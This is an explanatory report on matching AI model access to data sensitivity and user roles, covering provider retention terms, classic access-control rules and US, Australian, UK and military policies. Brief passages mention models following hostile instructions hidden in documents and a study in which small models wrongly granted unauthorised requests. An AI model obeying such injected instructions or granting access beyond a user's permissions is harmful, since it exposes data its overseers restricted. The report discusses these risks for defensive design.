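# Matching AI assistant access to the sensitivity of data and the role of the user

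## What does it mean to tier access to an AI assistant?

An AI assistant is a program, built on a large language model, that answers typed requests and can often read files, search the web and operate other software. Many organisations that hold sensitive information, such as government departments, armed forces, hospitals and banks, *tier* access to these programs. They allow different assistants, or different functions of one assistant, depending on the sensitivity of the data and the user's role.

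The broadest distinction between tiers is contractual. A *public assistant* is one that people use on the provider's ordinary consumer terms, with no agreement between the provider and their employer. An *approved assistant* is one that the employer has authorised for stated kinds of data. Both can use the same model, but they differ in what happens to the text.

### One prompt, out and back

Suppose an employee attaches a spreadsheet of pay totals by department and asks for a one-page summary.

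On a work computer, the employee and whoever administers the machine can see the file. The employer may also run data loss prevention (DLP) software, which inspects outgoing text and files and warns, blocks or logs when they look sensitive. On a private phone, the employer usually sees nothing. The app then encrypts the prompt and the file before sending them. OpenAI's *Business data privacy, security, and compliance* promises version 1.2 or higher of TLS, the standard encryption for web traffic. This protects the data from eavesdroppers on the network, but the provider can still read it because it has to decrypt the text to run the model on it.

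Before the model runs, the assistant's software assembles the input. Besides what the employee typed, this can include earlier chats, descriptions of available tools, and company documents that the software fetches because they look relevant (a step called *retrieval*). *Chain-of-Authorization* (2026) formalizes this with separate permission labels for the user's query, the outside context and the tools, and a further set for the user. The separation matters because an employee may be allowed to ask a question but not to see the document that answers it.

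The answer comes back over the same encrypted link. What stays behind depends on the terms.

In 2025, AI providers kept much of the data that users entered under consumer terms. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 28 policy documents from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI and found that all six appeared to train on users' chats by default. (For Amazon, this finding relied on a notice in the chat window because its written policies did not cover the point.) Google's terms allowed training on uploaded files, while Microsoft's excluded the files' contents. Google kept chats for 18 months by default, and for three years if human reviewers had read them. Anthropic kept them for 30 days if the user had opted out of training and for five years otherwise. Google told users not to enter confidential information. Deleting data did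 not always remove it. In May 2025, a US federal court ordered OpenAI to preserve consumer chats and data from its programming interface (API), even where users had deleted them (*Position*, 2025).

Business terms are stricter, which led King and colleagues to describe a "two-tiered system" of privacy. OpenAI does not train on business customers' data by default, but it does store their chats. According to OpenAI's *Data governance and compliance*, chats in its Enterprise and Business products stay in the user's account until the user deletes them, though the owners of an Enterprise workspace can set a different retention period. *Zero data retention* is a stronger commitment. In *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), OpenAI promises to keep neither prompts nor responses once it has processed an API request, except for images that its systems flag as possible child sexual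 abuse material.

Even a signed contract may not fix the retention period permanently. In August 2026, Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* reported that Anthropic required 30 days' retention from business customers who wanted its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Providers want such records because some misuse shows up only across many interactions. Anthropic's *Covered Models* help page adds that these policies "follow the model", including onto other companies' cloud platforms. Anthropic softened the arrangement in September. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* describes a system in which the records can sit in the customer's own cloud storage, under the customer's keys, and the alerts go to the customer. An employer that approves an assistant therefore has to approve a particular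 model on particular terms, not just a supplier.

### Three boundaries

Retention and training both concern the *provider boundary*, the line between the organisation and the company that runs the model. This boundary gets most of the attention, but two others matter as much, and even a perfect contract with the provider would not protect them.

The *colleague boundary* separates people in the same organisation who hold different permissions. If the assistant can search the company's files and shows a sales manager what the lawyer earns, the wrong colleague has seen that information, even though the provider has received nothing the contract did not allow.

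The *action boundary* separates answering from acting. A summary on a screen has no effect until a person uses it, but an assistant that can also email the summary may send it to the wrong list before anyone has looked. Web search also counts as acting, though less obviously, because a search query sends text out. King and colleagues quote an OpenAI page for consumers, according to which ChatGPT can use remembered details in queries to outside search providers. OpenAI's Enterprise plan lets administrators set permissions by role for connected apps, shared projects and web search, so a firm can allow the chat and withhold the rest. The risks are greater when an assistant can control physical equipment. In *enclawed*, a paper about the author's own security software for assistants, Metere (2026) points out that connecting an assistant to an electric door or a vehicle controller can turn a mistake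 in a chat into property damage or injury.

In the design that *APPA* (2026) sets out, the model may only propose an action, and ordinary software outside the model checks the proposal against fixed rules before it goes ahead. This is because a model can make things up or follow hostile instructions hidden in a document. There is some evidence against letting the model decide. In *Role-Aware Language Models for Secure and Contextualized Access Control in Organizations*, Almheiri, Kongrat and colleagues (2025) trained six small open models, of 3 to 8 billion parameters, to grant or refuse requests according to the user's role. On one of their datasets, the models wrongly granted between 20 and 34 percent of unauthorised requests, depending on the model and the training method. Today's best models would presumably do better, but they would still make some errors, which is a weakness in access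 control.

### Labels, clearances and roles

Rules about any of these boundaries need a vocabulary, and most of it is decades older than AI assistants.

*Data classification* means sorting information into levels by the damage its disclosure would do, with handling rules for each level. Metere's default levels, for instance, run from PUBLIC through INTERNAL, CONFIDENTIAL and RESTRICTED to RESTRICTED-PLUS. A person's *clearance* is the highest level that person may read. *Need to know* adds the condition that the person's work must require the particular information. An officer with the highest clearance is not entitled to read the files of a project they don't work on.

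*Role-based access control* grants permissions to job roles rather than to each person separately. It is easy to run, and a new payroll officer gets the right access on the first morning. Senior roles often inherit whatever their subordinates may see, which is convenient but conflicts with the need-to-know principle, since the chief executive ends up with access to everything. Metere objects that roles alone do not account for how sensitive the data is. *Attribute-based access control* uses more facts about the request, such as the type of record, the time, the place or the device. *LLMAC* (Zisad, 2026) gives the example of a doctor who may open patient records only during working hours and inside the hospital. This approach is more complex, because somebody has to write all those conditions and keep them consistent.

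### The rules of 1973

The classic statement of how levels and clearances fit together comes from two researchers at the MITRE Corporation, who were working for the US Air Force. Bell and LaPadula (1973), in *Secure Computer Systems*, described a computer as a set of *subjects* (running programs, which stand in for users) and *objects* (files and other data). A subject $S$ may have access to an object $O$ only if

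$$f_1(S) \ge f_2(O) \quad \text{and} \quad f_3(S) \supseteq f_4(O).$$

Here $f_1(S)$ is the subject's clearance, $f_2(O)$ is the object's classification, and $f_3(S)$ and $f_4(O)$ are their respective need-to-know categories. Subjects can read only objects that are at or below their clearance level and within their categories.

That condition doesn't stop someone with a high clearance from opening a secret file and copying it into an unclassified one, where anyone might read it. The first report described a version of this problem, and the second volume in the series solved it with the *\*-property*, now usually known as "no write down", which forbids writing below one's level. Bell (1974) explained in *Secure Computer Systems* that once high material enters a low file, the file's true level no longer matches the level on record, and the system "has lost the ability to control the situation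 accurately".

Bell's version applies the rule to a subject's *current* level, which may be lower than the subject's clearance. An officer with a secret clearance can write an unclassified memo if no secret file is open at the time. Bell also exempted trusted subjects, but only after someone had shown that they would not mix levels.

Both rules carry over to assistants. An employee who pastes a secret into an assistant authorised only for less sensitive material breaks the writing rule by moving the secret to a lower level, even though the employee was entitled to read it. An assistant that answers from a file the user may not open breaks the reading rule on the user's behalf. Recognising the second breach requires treating the assistant as a stand-in for the user. If the assistant runs under its own account with access to everything, every read looks legitimate.

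The model has well-known limits. It protects only secrecy, so it does little to stop an assistant from deleting the wrong file. It also assumes the labels are correct, so access tiers based on it are only as reliable as those labels. Bell and LaPadula proved that a system can lower the classification of files while it runs and still be "secure" by their definition, so a firm that relabelled everything as public would meet that definition. McLean (1987) objected that the central theorem can be proved even for systems that contradict the model's idea of security.

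### A worked example

An invented firm has three levels of data, two roles and three assistants. Public data is anything on the firm's website, Internal data includes departmental budgets, and Restricted data includes individual pay. The payroll officer is cleared for Restricted data and the sales manager for Internal. One assistant is public. The firm has approved assistant A for data up to Internal and assistant B for data up to Restricted, and has connected B to the payroll files. The table's cells show who may put each kind of data into each assistant.

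| Data | Public assistant | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Both roles | Both roles | Payroll officer |
| Internal | Nobody | Both roles | Payroll officer |
| Restricted | Nobody | Nobody | Payroll officer |

The three "Nobody" cells follow from the writing rule. The reading rule excludes the sales manager from the last column, since B might answer from payroll files. A firm that trusted B to check each user's permissions could allow more uses. Even permitted uses have a drawback. If the payroll officer polishes a press release in B, the result is treated as Restricted under the strict approach until someone with the authority lowers the label.

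The pay spreadsheet from earlier is labeled Internal and gives one total per department, with no names. The sales manager wants assistant A to summarize it, which the table allows. But the legal department has only one employee, so its total is that lawyer's salary.

The sheet's label allows what the sales manager did, but its contents mean the manager has read above clearance and entered Restricted data into an Internal assistant. Metere adopts the usual rule for mixed material, that a combination takes the highest label of its parts. Under that rule the whole sheet is Restricted and only the payroll officer and assistant B can use it, a severe limit for the sake of one row. Deleting the row does not help if the sheet still shows a grand total, because anyone can subtract the other rows to recover the figure. Merging legal with a larger department would mostly work. But someone has to notice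 the problem first, and DLP software that searches for names or bank details would find none here.

### Exposure and harm

Suppose nobody notices, and the sales manager gets the summary. Has anything bad happened?

*Exposure* means that data has reached a system or a person that the rules exclude, whether or not damage follows. This is close to what Bell and LaPadula called a compromise, which they defined as access without sufficient clearance or without need to know. Their definition doesn't include consequences. *Harm* is the damage that follows from an exposure, such as fraud, injury to a patient, or the loss of a secret to an adversary. If the sales manager never looks at the legal row and the provider deletes its copy after 30 days, there was an exposure but probably no harm. If the figure spreads around the office and the lawyer resigns, there was also harm.

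The odds that exposure leads to harm depend on things the table leaves out, such as how long the copy survives, who can read it and what they would gain from using it. An assistant can also do harm without exposing any data, for instance by opening the wrong valve, and that harm needs to be counted separately.

The distinction between exposure and harm matters for evidence because exposures are much easier to count. Software can log every upload it blocks, but harm may surface years later, somewhere else, with nothing to connect it to a particular prompt. A firm that reports 10,000 blocked uploads has counted attempted exposures, and nobody can work out from that number how many frauds or injuries the blocks prevented.

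## Which data may civil servants put into an AI assistant?

Most civilian governments try to prevent data exposure by telling staff what they may type into or upload to an AI assistant. Suppose an official in a fisheries department has drafted a briefing on an unannounced change to fishing licences. The draft names nobody and has only the routine marking that most government documents carry. May the official paste it into a public assistant to tidy the prose?

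Civil servants in Australia may usually put data into an AI assistant, but those in the US Interior Department may not. In Britain the rules vary by department, and in at least one department they differ from one web page to another.

### United States

The US government protects two broad kinds of information. *Classified* information is kept secret for national security. *Controlled unclassified information* (CUI) is unclassified information that a law or policy still requires agencies to protect. The Information Security Oversight Office, part of the National Archives, oversees the handling of both. Its *ISOO Notice 2026-01*, issued on 30 March 2026, explains how the existing rules apply to AI. The notice prohibits agency staff from entering either kind of information into an AI system that connects to the internet, to infrastructure outside the agency's control, or "otherwise" to an environment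 without the right accreditation (a formal finding that a system meets the security standards for a given kind of data).

The wording allows two readings. If any one of those connections is enough, the ban covers nearly every commercial assistant, including cloud services that the government has already authorised for CUI, since they run on another company's servers. If "otherwise" makes the internet and outside infrastructure mere examples of unaccredited environments, only the missing accreditation counts. The narrower reading is more plausible. The office also advises agencies to bring together their technology, security, CUI and classification staff to decide whether a system may receive protected data, and they would have little to discuss if the ban already covered every connected system. Still, an official who read only the ban could reasonably conclude that it does. (The drafting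 is careless in another way too. Read literally, the sentence forbids CUI in environments "that meet the standards for protection of CUI".)

To help with those discussions, the office defines three types of AI system. An *open* system continually takes in new data and adapts to it, such as a chatbot that learns from what users enter. A *closed* system's behavior stays fixed after deployment until a developer or administrator changes it. A *one-way* system (formally, "asymmetric open/closed") takes in outside information, but what users enter stays within their own session or a boundary the administrator has set.

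An ordinary chatbot under an enterprise contract fits none of these neatly.

| Feature of the chatbot | Type it suggests |
|---|---|
| The model stays the same between releases | Closed |
| The provider does not train on the customer's chats | Closed or one-way |
| The same question can produce different answers | Open |
| Retrieval adds current documents to the prompt | One-way |
| Web search sends queries to outside companies | Open |

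A one-way system is the closest match, provided web search is off. The office lists public web data among the things a one-way system may take in, but a live search also sends text out. The agency could avoid this by storing a copy of the web material inside its own boundary and refreshing it occasionally.

The definition also leaves unclear where the administrator's boundary lies. Even under an enterprise contract, prompts are sent to the provider. The chatbot can therefore count as one-way if the boundary includes the provider's servers, but almost no commercial chatbot qualifies if the boundary stops at the agency's own network.

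The office lists deterministic behaviour, meaning the same output for the same input, as a characteristic of closed systems, but this has no bearing on secrecy. A chatbot doesn't disclose anything by varying its wording, and a deterministic program could still send every prompt to an outsider. Fortunately, the categories have little practical effect, because the office doesn't attach a data level to any of them. CUI still may not be entered into a closed system on an unaccredited server.

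Six weeks earlier, the Interior Department had dealt with the web search problem more directly in McMaster's *Policy on Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI)*, signed on 18 February 2026. The policy relies on a *trust boundary*, a security perimeter around the systems that may hold sensitive data. Only tools inside an approved boundary may receive such data. The policy treats any sharing or processing outside the boundary as a leak, whether or not it causes harm.

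The policy applies that test to individual functions as well as whole products. A "work" mode that combines prompts with the user's email and files may handle sensitive data if the department has authorised and configured it for that purpose. A "web" mode that sends text from the prompt over public networks is not allowed to handle sensitive data, even within the same assistant.

Interior staff may use even personal free accounts for data that isn't sensitive. But Interior's examples of sensitive data include "pre-decisional information" alongside personal details, procurement material and CUI. The fisheries draft is pre-decisional because the government hasn't announced the change, so it has to stay inside the boundary. A bureau's leadership determines which boundary a tool operates in, while the user determines whether the data is sensitive by checking its markings or asking someone. An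 early draft may not be marked as sensitive.

The US Department of Energy leaves less of that decision to the user. Its *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025), approved on 29 December 2025, sets an input limit for each tool. If the department has approved a tool only for open data, staff may not enter proprietary information, controlled unclassified information (CUI) or personal details. Anyone unsure about classification or sensitivity must consult a specialist before using the tool. This is usually a derivative classifier, an employee authorized to apply existing classification decisions to new documents. If no specialist is available, staff take the question to the department's AI or information security chief.

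Energy also applies the limit to prompts "whether independent or aggregated", so several prompts that are harmless individually can break it together. If an assistant produces controlled information in an answer, staff must follow the department's procedures for data spills. The policy exempts most basic and applied research, which is a large gap because the department runs the national laboratories. Older security rules still apply there.

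The best overview of how well agencies cope with this is *Artificial Intelligence* (July 2025) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. GAO collected the views of officials at 12 agencies, all of which restricted generative AI in some way. The General Services Administration and the Department of Homeland Security allowed commercial tools only with publicly available information, which would exclude the fisheries draft.

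Officials at 10 of the 12 agencies said that existing federal policy might not account for generative AI or could obstruct its adoption. Six agencies had difficulty keeping their own usage policies current. Three reported delays in buying commercial products while they waited for authorisation under FedRAMP, the government's security programme for cloud services. These delays affect the tiers because an agency still waiting for its approved assistant may have only public ones to offer. Five agencies said that strict data security requirements might prevent some research with generative AI.

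Defense Department officials raised a problem that input rules can't solve. A model might combine unclassified facts from its training data into something classified, even if nobody entered classified information.

These are officials' own accounts, and GAO did not measure how long the delays lasted or how much work they prevented. The interviews also predate all three of the policies above. Agencies evidently kept making plans despite the obstacles. Across the 11 agencies with published inventories, reported uses of generative AI rose from 32 in 2023 to 282 in 2024, but 159 of the 282 were still at the stage of a stated need, a purchase or development.

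### Australia

Australia allows more unpublished material into public assistants than these US agencies do. Its OFFICIAL marking covers routine government information, and OFFICIAL: Sensitive covers information whose release would do limited damage. The higher markings are PROTECTED, SECRET and TOP SECRET.

The Department of Home Affairs' *Policy Advisory* 001-2025 lets agencies use OFFICIAL information with generative AI. The department's *Protective Security Policy Advisories under the PSPF* (2025) dates the advisory to 7 October 2025. (The PSPF, or Protective Security Policy Framework, is the government's security rulebook.) Most of the conditions concern the supplier. Agencies may give staff access to products from OpenAI, Anthropic or any of 16 certified hosting companies, which include Amazon, Google and Microsoft. For other suppliers, the agency must first assess the risk of foreign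 ownership, control or influence. Agencies must also follow their usual process for authorising new technology and train staff to handle classified information. None of these conditions requires an enterprise contract, so permission to enter OFFICIAL data does not depend on whether a product has business or consumer terms, although those terms matter greatly for data retention and model training.

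On 13 October, the Digital Transformation Agency (2025) published guidance for staff and matching guidance for agencies. It replaced a more cautious interim version, as the law firm Mallesons' *Not sensitive?* explains. Under the staff guidance, *Using public generative AI tools safely and responsibly*, staff may put OFFICIAL information into public assistants, subject to their employer's own policy, but nothing marked OFFICIAL: Sensitive or above. They also may not enter personal information, whatever its marking, or other people's copyright material.

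In the same guidance, the agency tells staff to assume that anything they enter could become public. Taken literally, that would rule out much of what the agency has just permitted. The official who wrote the fisheries draft may enter it because it is OFFICIAL, but would be unlikely to do so if they expected it to become public before the minister's announcement. Presumably the agency means the warning to make staff think twice, but it doesn't say which instruction takes priority.

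The Digital Transformation Agency's guidance for employers, *Managing access to public generative AI tools*, recommends enabling access by default where appropriate, taking into account staff roles and clearances. One reason it gives is that restricting access drives staff to unapproved tools. It also suggests upload blockers, warning screens and data loss prevention software as safeguards.

The limit for public assistants does not seem to have changed since. iTnews' *Home Affairs to unleash AI on sensitive government data* reports that after the advisory came out, Home Affairs began consulting suppliers about rules for PROTECTED data. However, the department's *PSPF Release 2026 now available* lists training on AI use among the year's changes, but no new data level for AI. GovTech Review's *Getting the basics right* describes Policy Advisory 001-2026, which covers cyber security as AI becomes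 more capable.

Individual departments already allow more sensitive data in assistants they run themselves. A freedom of information request led to the release of the Finance Department's internal rules, in versions from March and April 2026. IDM's *FOI Reveals Finance AI Recordkeeping Rules* reports that the classification of the data determines which tool staff may use, whatever the task. Staff may enter only unofficial and non-sensitive official information into public assistants. The same limit applies to Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat, even though it comes from the department's own software supplier. Staff also may not enter personal, sensitive or protected information into the fully licensed Copilot in web mode. They may enter sensitive and protected material only into the fully licensed Copilot in work mode, inside the department's own systems, and only for a registered use.

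Three of the four options are called Copilot, and one of those has a much higher limit than the other two. Finance distinguishes between work and web modes, as Interior does, which suggests that the product's design has shaped the rules in both countries. An employee with a full licence can change the permitted level of data by switching modes.

The March version required staff to register the use of personal information, but the April draft referred them to the Privacy Team instead. Anyone using personal information with the full licence must first complete a preliminary privacy assessment. The Department of Finance tells staff who are unsure whether a use is approved to ask their supervisor, and to register the use if it has no approval.

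The Department of Finance's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Transparency Statement* confirms that Copilot may handle information up to PROTECTED on the internal network. This seems to conflict with iTnews' understanding that Home Affairs' policy did not allow generative AI for data above OFFICIAL. Most likely, Home Affairs' advisory gives agencies general permission for OFFICIAL data, while use with more sensitive data depends on each agency's authorisation of its own systems. Finance also refuses any use that would still carry a medium or high risk after safeguards.

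### United Kingdom

It is hard to say which central rule is in force in Britain. The UK Government's *Guidance to civil servants on use of generative AI*, last updated on 29 January 2024, told staff never to enter personal data, classified or sensitive material, or anything that revealed the government's intentions. The last restriction would have ruled out the fisheries draft. The *Generative AI Framework for HMG* replaced that guidance, and the AI Playbook replaced the framework on 10 February 2025.

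The Playbook (UK Government, 2025) sets an even clearer test for public AI applications. Staff must not enter official information unless the government has already published it or cleared it for publication. The government's reason is that departments can't easily control what goes into a public tool and have to rely on educating their users.

The Playbook's status then became doubtful. In a written answer of 20 March 2026, Lloyd (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, told the House of Lords on the government's behalf that a website called the AI Knowledge Hub "supersedes" the Playbook. But the Government Digital Service had planned to revise the Playbook's section on buying AI in April 2026, which suggests it expected the Playbook to remain in use.

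The replacement, the AI Knowledge Hub, doesn't settle which data civil servants may put into an AI assistant either. Its ten principles tell teams to follow their own organisation's policies on security and data handling, and its "About" page says it is "not a comprehensive source of AI policy". Its draft page *Using AI ethically and sustainably* tells staff to use systems that their department provides and to leave out personal information, but it also refers them to departmental policy. It is unclear whether the Playbook's publication test still binds anyone.

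On 1 October, Koopman (2026) reported in *AI minister updates guidance after 'don’t thank ChatGPT' advice to civil servants* that the AI minister had ordered changes to advice urging civil servants to limit their use of AI.

For practical purposes, then, the department's rule is the one that counts. The Department for Work and Pensions' *Artificial Intelligence Security Policy*, updated on 9 April 2026, allows staff with a business need to use any AI tool that they can reach on a work device. They need approval from a governance board before they enter any of the following:

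- data marked OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE or above (in the UK, SENSITIVE is a handling caveat on the OFFICIAL level)
- personal data
- the department's unpublished software code

Ordinary OFFICIAL data is not on the list, so an official in the department could apparently paste the fisheries draft into an online assistant without asking anybody, if the draft had no SENSITIVE caveat and the department had not blocked the site. The Playbook would forbid this. The department is also more flexible about more sensitive data, since its boards can approve OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE data for a particular use and the policy sets no absolute upper limit on sensitivity.

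This approval covers a specific use of a product, so a team that has permission to run an assistant on anonymous statistics has to go back to a board if it later wants to add personal data. The department may also block online tools until someone asks for access, and it bars the Chinese assistant DeepSeek outright. The same three kinds of data need explicit approval when suppliers use AI on the department's business.

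The Department for Environment, Food and Rural Affairs (Defra), Britain's actual fisheries department, has a clearer scheme on paper. Its *Using data with AI* is a grid of data types and tools, much like the invented firm's. OFFICIAL data may go into a public assistant if the user has turned off model training and chat history. OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE data may go into an enterprise tool such as Microsoft 365 Copilot, and SECRET data may not go into any of the tools. Models that the department hosts itself are closed to OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE data by default, and staff must speak to the department's AI team before using them for such data.

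The data officials may enter also depends on their device. On a personal laptop, they may use approved tools with public or OFFICIAL information, but may not enter OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE material, even into an assistant that is approved for such material on work machines.

Under the grid, the fisheries draft could go into ChatGPT with the right settings. But Defra's guidance for its software developers allows ChatGPT and Gemini only with information already in the public domain. Neither page is dated, but the developer guidance is probably older, because it lists Anthropic's Claude as still under review, whereas Defra's *Keeping data safe* names Anthropic among the companies that may receive the department's prompts. An official who found the developer guidance first could not easily tell that it was probably the older page.

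Analysts who work on GOV.UK, the government's main website, follow a still stricter rule. *Using AI for analysis in GOV.UK* forbids them to upload any data to tools not covered by an enterprise agreement. Their datasets sometimes contain personal information despite their best efforts to remove it, so they don't rely on judging whether a particular file is free of it.

### Canada and Oregon

Canada's rule is similar in form to Australia's. The Government of Canada's *Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI) in your daily work*, a one-page summary for staff, bars protected, classified and personal information from public tools and permits "suitable unclassified information". Canada uses "protected" for sensitive information outside national security. Whether the fisheries draft counts as "suitable" depends on the official's discretion and the department's guidance.

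American states make their own rules. Oregon's interim guidance for its executive agencies restricted Microsoft Copilot and similar tools to Level 1 ("Published") and Level 2 ("Limited") data, the lowest levels in the state's classification policy. The limit was easy to remember, but it applied to the product regardless of the contract, so an agency that bought a better-protected version could not use it with more sensitive data. The Australian Finance Department, by contrast, treats two modes of the same Copilot licence as different tiers.

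### The rules side by side

The table lists eight of these rules. "Public" and "approved" describe the assistants, and the last column shows who resolves doubts about the data.

| Issuing body | Date | Highest level, public | Highest level, approved | Who decides doubtful cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information Security Oversight Office (US) | 30 March 2026 | Anything below CUI | Whatever the system's accreditation covers | Agency technology, security, CUI and classification staff |
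| Interior (US), McMaster | 18 February 2026 | Non-sensitive data | Sensitive data, including CUI | The user, from markings or by asking |
| US Department of Energy | 29 December 2025 | Set by the tool's approval | Set by the tool's approval | A classification specialist |
| Digital Transformation Agency (Australia) | 13 October 2025 | OFFICIAL, without personal data | Left to each agency | The user, under agency policy |
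| Department of Finance (Australia) | March and April 2026 | OFFICIAL, if not sensitive | PROTECTED | A supervisor, or the Privacy Team for personal data |
| UK Government, AI Playbook | 10 February 2025 (status unclear) | Published or cleared for publication | Left to each department | The department |
| Department for Work and Pensions (UK) | 9 April 2026 | OFFICIAL, or higher with approval | OFFICIAL, or higher with approval | A governance board |
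| Defra (UK) | Undated | OFFICIAL, with privacy settings on | OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE | The data's owner or the AI team |

None of the national rules lets staff put classified or personal data into a public assistant on their own authority. The rules also broadly agree that staff may put more kinds of data into an approved assistant than into a public one. The Department for Work and Pensions allows this by approving particular uses, while the others mostly rely on the choice of tool.

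The Playbook and Australia's guidance differ on unpublished routine material, which is what most civil servants work with all day. The difference is partly about risk and partly about how much judgement to expect of staff. Almost anyone can check in a minute whether the government has published something, which is the Playbook's test, while Australia's test of whether it is sensitive requires a view about what could go wrong if the text got out. The Playbook's test is therefore easier to follow, but it is also much more restrictive because it excludes nearly every draft that an official might want help with.

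British and Australian officials may both have permission to enter OFFICIAL data into an AI assistant, but each government defines OFFICIAL for itself. An Australian official might have to give a document a higher marking than a British one would.

### What staff must judge for themselves

All of these rules depend on the user knowing what the data is. Markings help when someone uploads a finished document, but much less when an official types a question from memory, because the prompt is new text that nobody has marked. Bell and LaPadula's model relies on existing labels, but a chatbot user writes a prompt and sends it right away.

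Rules for doubtful cases have a related weakness. Energy sends the user to a classifier, and Defra tells staff not to proceed until they know the classification. Both rules are sensible, but they work only if the user has a doubt. An official who is sure the fisheries draft is harmless will not consult anybody.

Staff also have to know which assistant they are using. The Digital Transformation Agency warns that public and enterprise tools can look alike, such as Microsoft Copilot, which is public, and Microsoft 365 Copilot, which is an enterprise product. Finance Department staff must also know which licence they hold and which mode is on. Defra's rule for OFFICIAL data depends on two privacy settings, so an otherwise permitted prompt breaks the rule if the user has forgotten to change them.

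Sensitive data can be hard to remove completely. Defra requires staff to strip all personal data from anything they enter into an AI assistant, and it lists places where such data is easily missed, such as log files, screenshots and test data in software code. It treats automatic redaction tools as a "best effort" and makes the team responsible for checking the result.

Departments can make some of these decisions for users. Blocking a website requires no judgement from users, and neither does a rule like the GOV.UK analysts', which forbids every upload to a whole class of tools. But such measures also stop harmless uses. Energy's rule on aggregated prompts, by contrast, leaves the judgement to the user. An official who asks ten innocuous questions over a fortnight has to remember the earlier nine and work out what all ten would reveal together, and document markings do not help with this.

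## How do armed forces separate assistants by classification?

Armed forces rely less on users to keep secrets out of the wrong assistant. The US military keeps secret and unclassified work on separate networks, each with its own assistants, so an officer can't accidentally paste a secret file into an assistant on the unclassified network.

Within each network, staff still have to judge what data they may enter into an assistant. Most of the published rules cover the unclassified network, where the data ranges from canteen menus to Social Security numbers.

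### Impact Levels

The US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, rates cloud services on a scale of *Impact Levels* (IL). The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA)'s *Cloud Service Provider (CSP) Security Requirements Guide (SRG)* (2025) defines the scale. The level depends on how sensitive the data is and how much damage would follow if someone leaked it, altered it or made it unavailable. The numbering skips 1 and 3.

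| Level | Data | Who may share the infrastructure | How military users connect |
|---|---|---|---|
| IL2 | Public data, and non-CUI data whose disclosure would do limited damage | Anyone, including the public | The internet |
| IL4 | CUI | Mainly governments and their contractors, with software keeping customers apart | NIPRNet, through approved gateways |
| IL5 | CUI that needs more protection, and unclassified national security systems | Federal bodies and contractors working for them | NIPRNet, through approved gateways |
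| IL6 | Classified data up to SECRET | Federal bodies and contractors working for them, on dedicated infrastructure | SIPRNet, or another approved secret circuit |

NIPRNet is the department's unclassified network, and SIPRNet is its secret network. DISA's scale stops at SECRET, but officials also speak of Impact Level 7, which Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) describes as "a semi-official term" for the most highly classified systems.

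The biggest change is between IL5 and IL6. An IL6 service, including the systems the supplier uses to manage it, must run in a closed environment in a building approved for classified work. DISA expects the supplier to install an exact or close copy of its commercial product there. A secret-level assistant can therefore use the same model as a public one, but it runs on different machines and different people have access to it.

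In effect, the department enforces Bell and LaPadula's "no write down" rule with separate hardware. To move a secret off SIPRNet, an officer would have to retype it on another machine or carry it across, which is much harder to do by accident. It is still possible, and the Pentagon's inspector general has documented a similar problem with messaging apps.

A designated official, not the ordinary user, categorises each mission's data and picks the level to match. DISA then authorises services to operate at that level. Each authorisation covers one service, not the company that provides it, so approval of a military version of ChatGPT doesn't extend to the public website.

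The separation is much weaker between IL5 and the public internet. NIPRNet has gateways to the internet, so a Marine with CUI on the screen may be able to open a public assistant in the same browser, unless someone has blocked the site. Here the military, much like the civilian agencies covered by the Oversight Office's notice, relies on a written rule, any blocking software it has installed, and the user's judgement.

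### From NIPRGPT to GenAI.mil

The military's first widely used assistants for unclassified work were its own. The Air Force ran NIPRGPT, named after the unclassified network NIPRNet, and the Army ran CamoGPT.

According to the Department of the Air Force's *NIPRGPT Cybersecurity FAQ* (2025), as of July 2025 NIPRGPT operated at Impact Level 5 and accepted controlled unclassified information. Users could not enter classified information, export-controlled data, personally identifiable information or protected health information. The Air Force logged and audited every interaction, and users had to accept routine monitoring before logging in.

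The Army blocked NIPRGPT in April 2025 over "cybersecurity and data governance", despite the tool's IL5 authorisation, according to SOAA's *Despite Early Missteps, GenAI.mil Could Be a Force Multiplier*, an article from an association for special operations forces. About 700,000 people across the Pentagon had used NIPRGPT by the time it closed on 31 December 2025. CamoGPT remained in use. It can't search the web, but it can process secret data on SIPRNet.

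By then the department had a replacement, a platform called GenAI.mil, which it opened on 9 December 2025 with Google's Gemini for Government as the first model. The Pentagon's AI office, the CDAO, announced the launch in *The War Department Unleashes AI on New GenAI.mil Platform* (2025). Gemini was cleared for IL5. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told all staff to log in and use the platform immediately, and a pop-up on their computers read "I want YOU to use AI". A senior Army official told DefenseScoop that people in the office wondered whether someone had hacked them (*The era of GenAI.mil is here*).

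Users got little guidance beyond a ban on uploading personal data. Two concerns raised about the platform have little to do with its Impact Level. One defence official complained to DefenseScoop that answers drew on stored web pages by default, and that the average user would not know to look for the setting that turned this off. Tyler Saltsman, an Army veteran whose company builds AI systems for the military, warned that people naturally paste in too much to get a better answer, including planning details and internal emails.

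On 31 August 2026 the department added OpenAI's ChatGPT Mil and Grok for Government, a version of the xAI model sold under SpaceX's Starshield brand, to GenAI.mil, whose users had had only one supplier's models for almost nine months. Both are accredited at IL5, according to MeriTalk. Work on the military ChatGPT had started in February. Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026) partly explains why it took so long. The department won't put CUI on the commercial service, so it needs a separate environment. According to a former defence official, DISA builds that environment while the National Security Agency looks for ways an attacker might get in or the model might get out.

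The platform still grew. DefenseScoop reported 1.1 million unique users after almost two months, and 1.5 million users in June (*1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says*, 2026). By the end of August the total was more than 1.7 million, out of a workforce of over 3 million. On 24 September, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) reported more users in a single week than the platform had had in total by the end of August. If the department counted people the same way each time, at least a quarter of a million new users joined within weeks of the ChatGPT launch, more than over the whole summer.

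These are counts of people who logged in, and many of them may have barely used the system. In May the department reported 1.3 million users and "tens of millions" of prompts over five months, an average of fewer than 80 per user.

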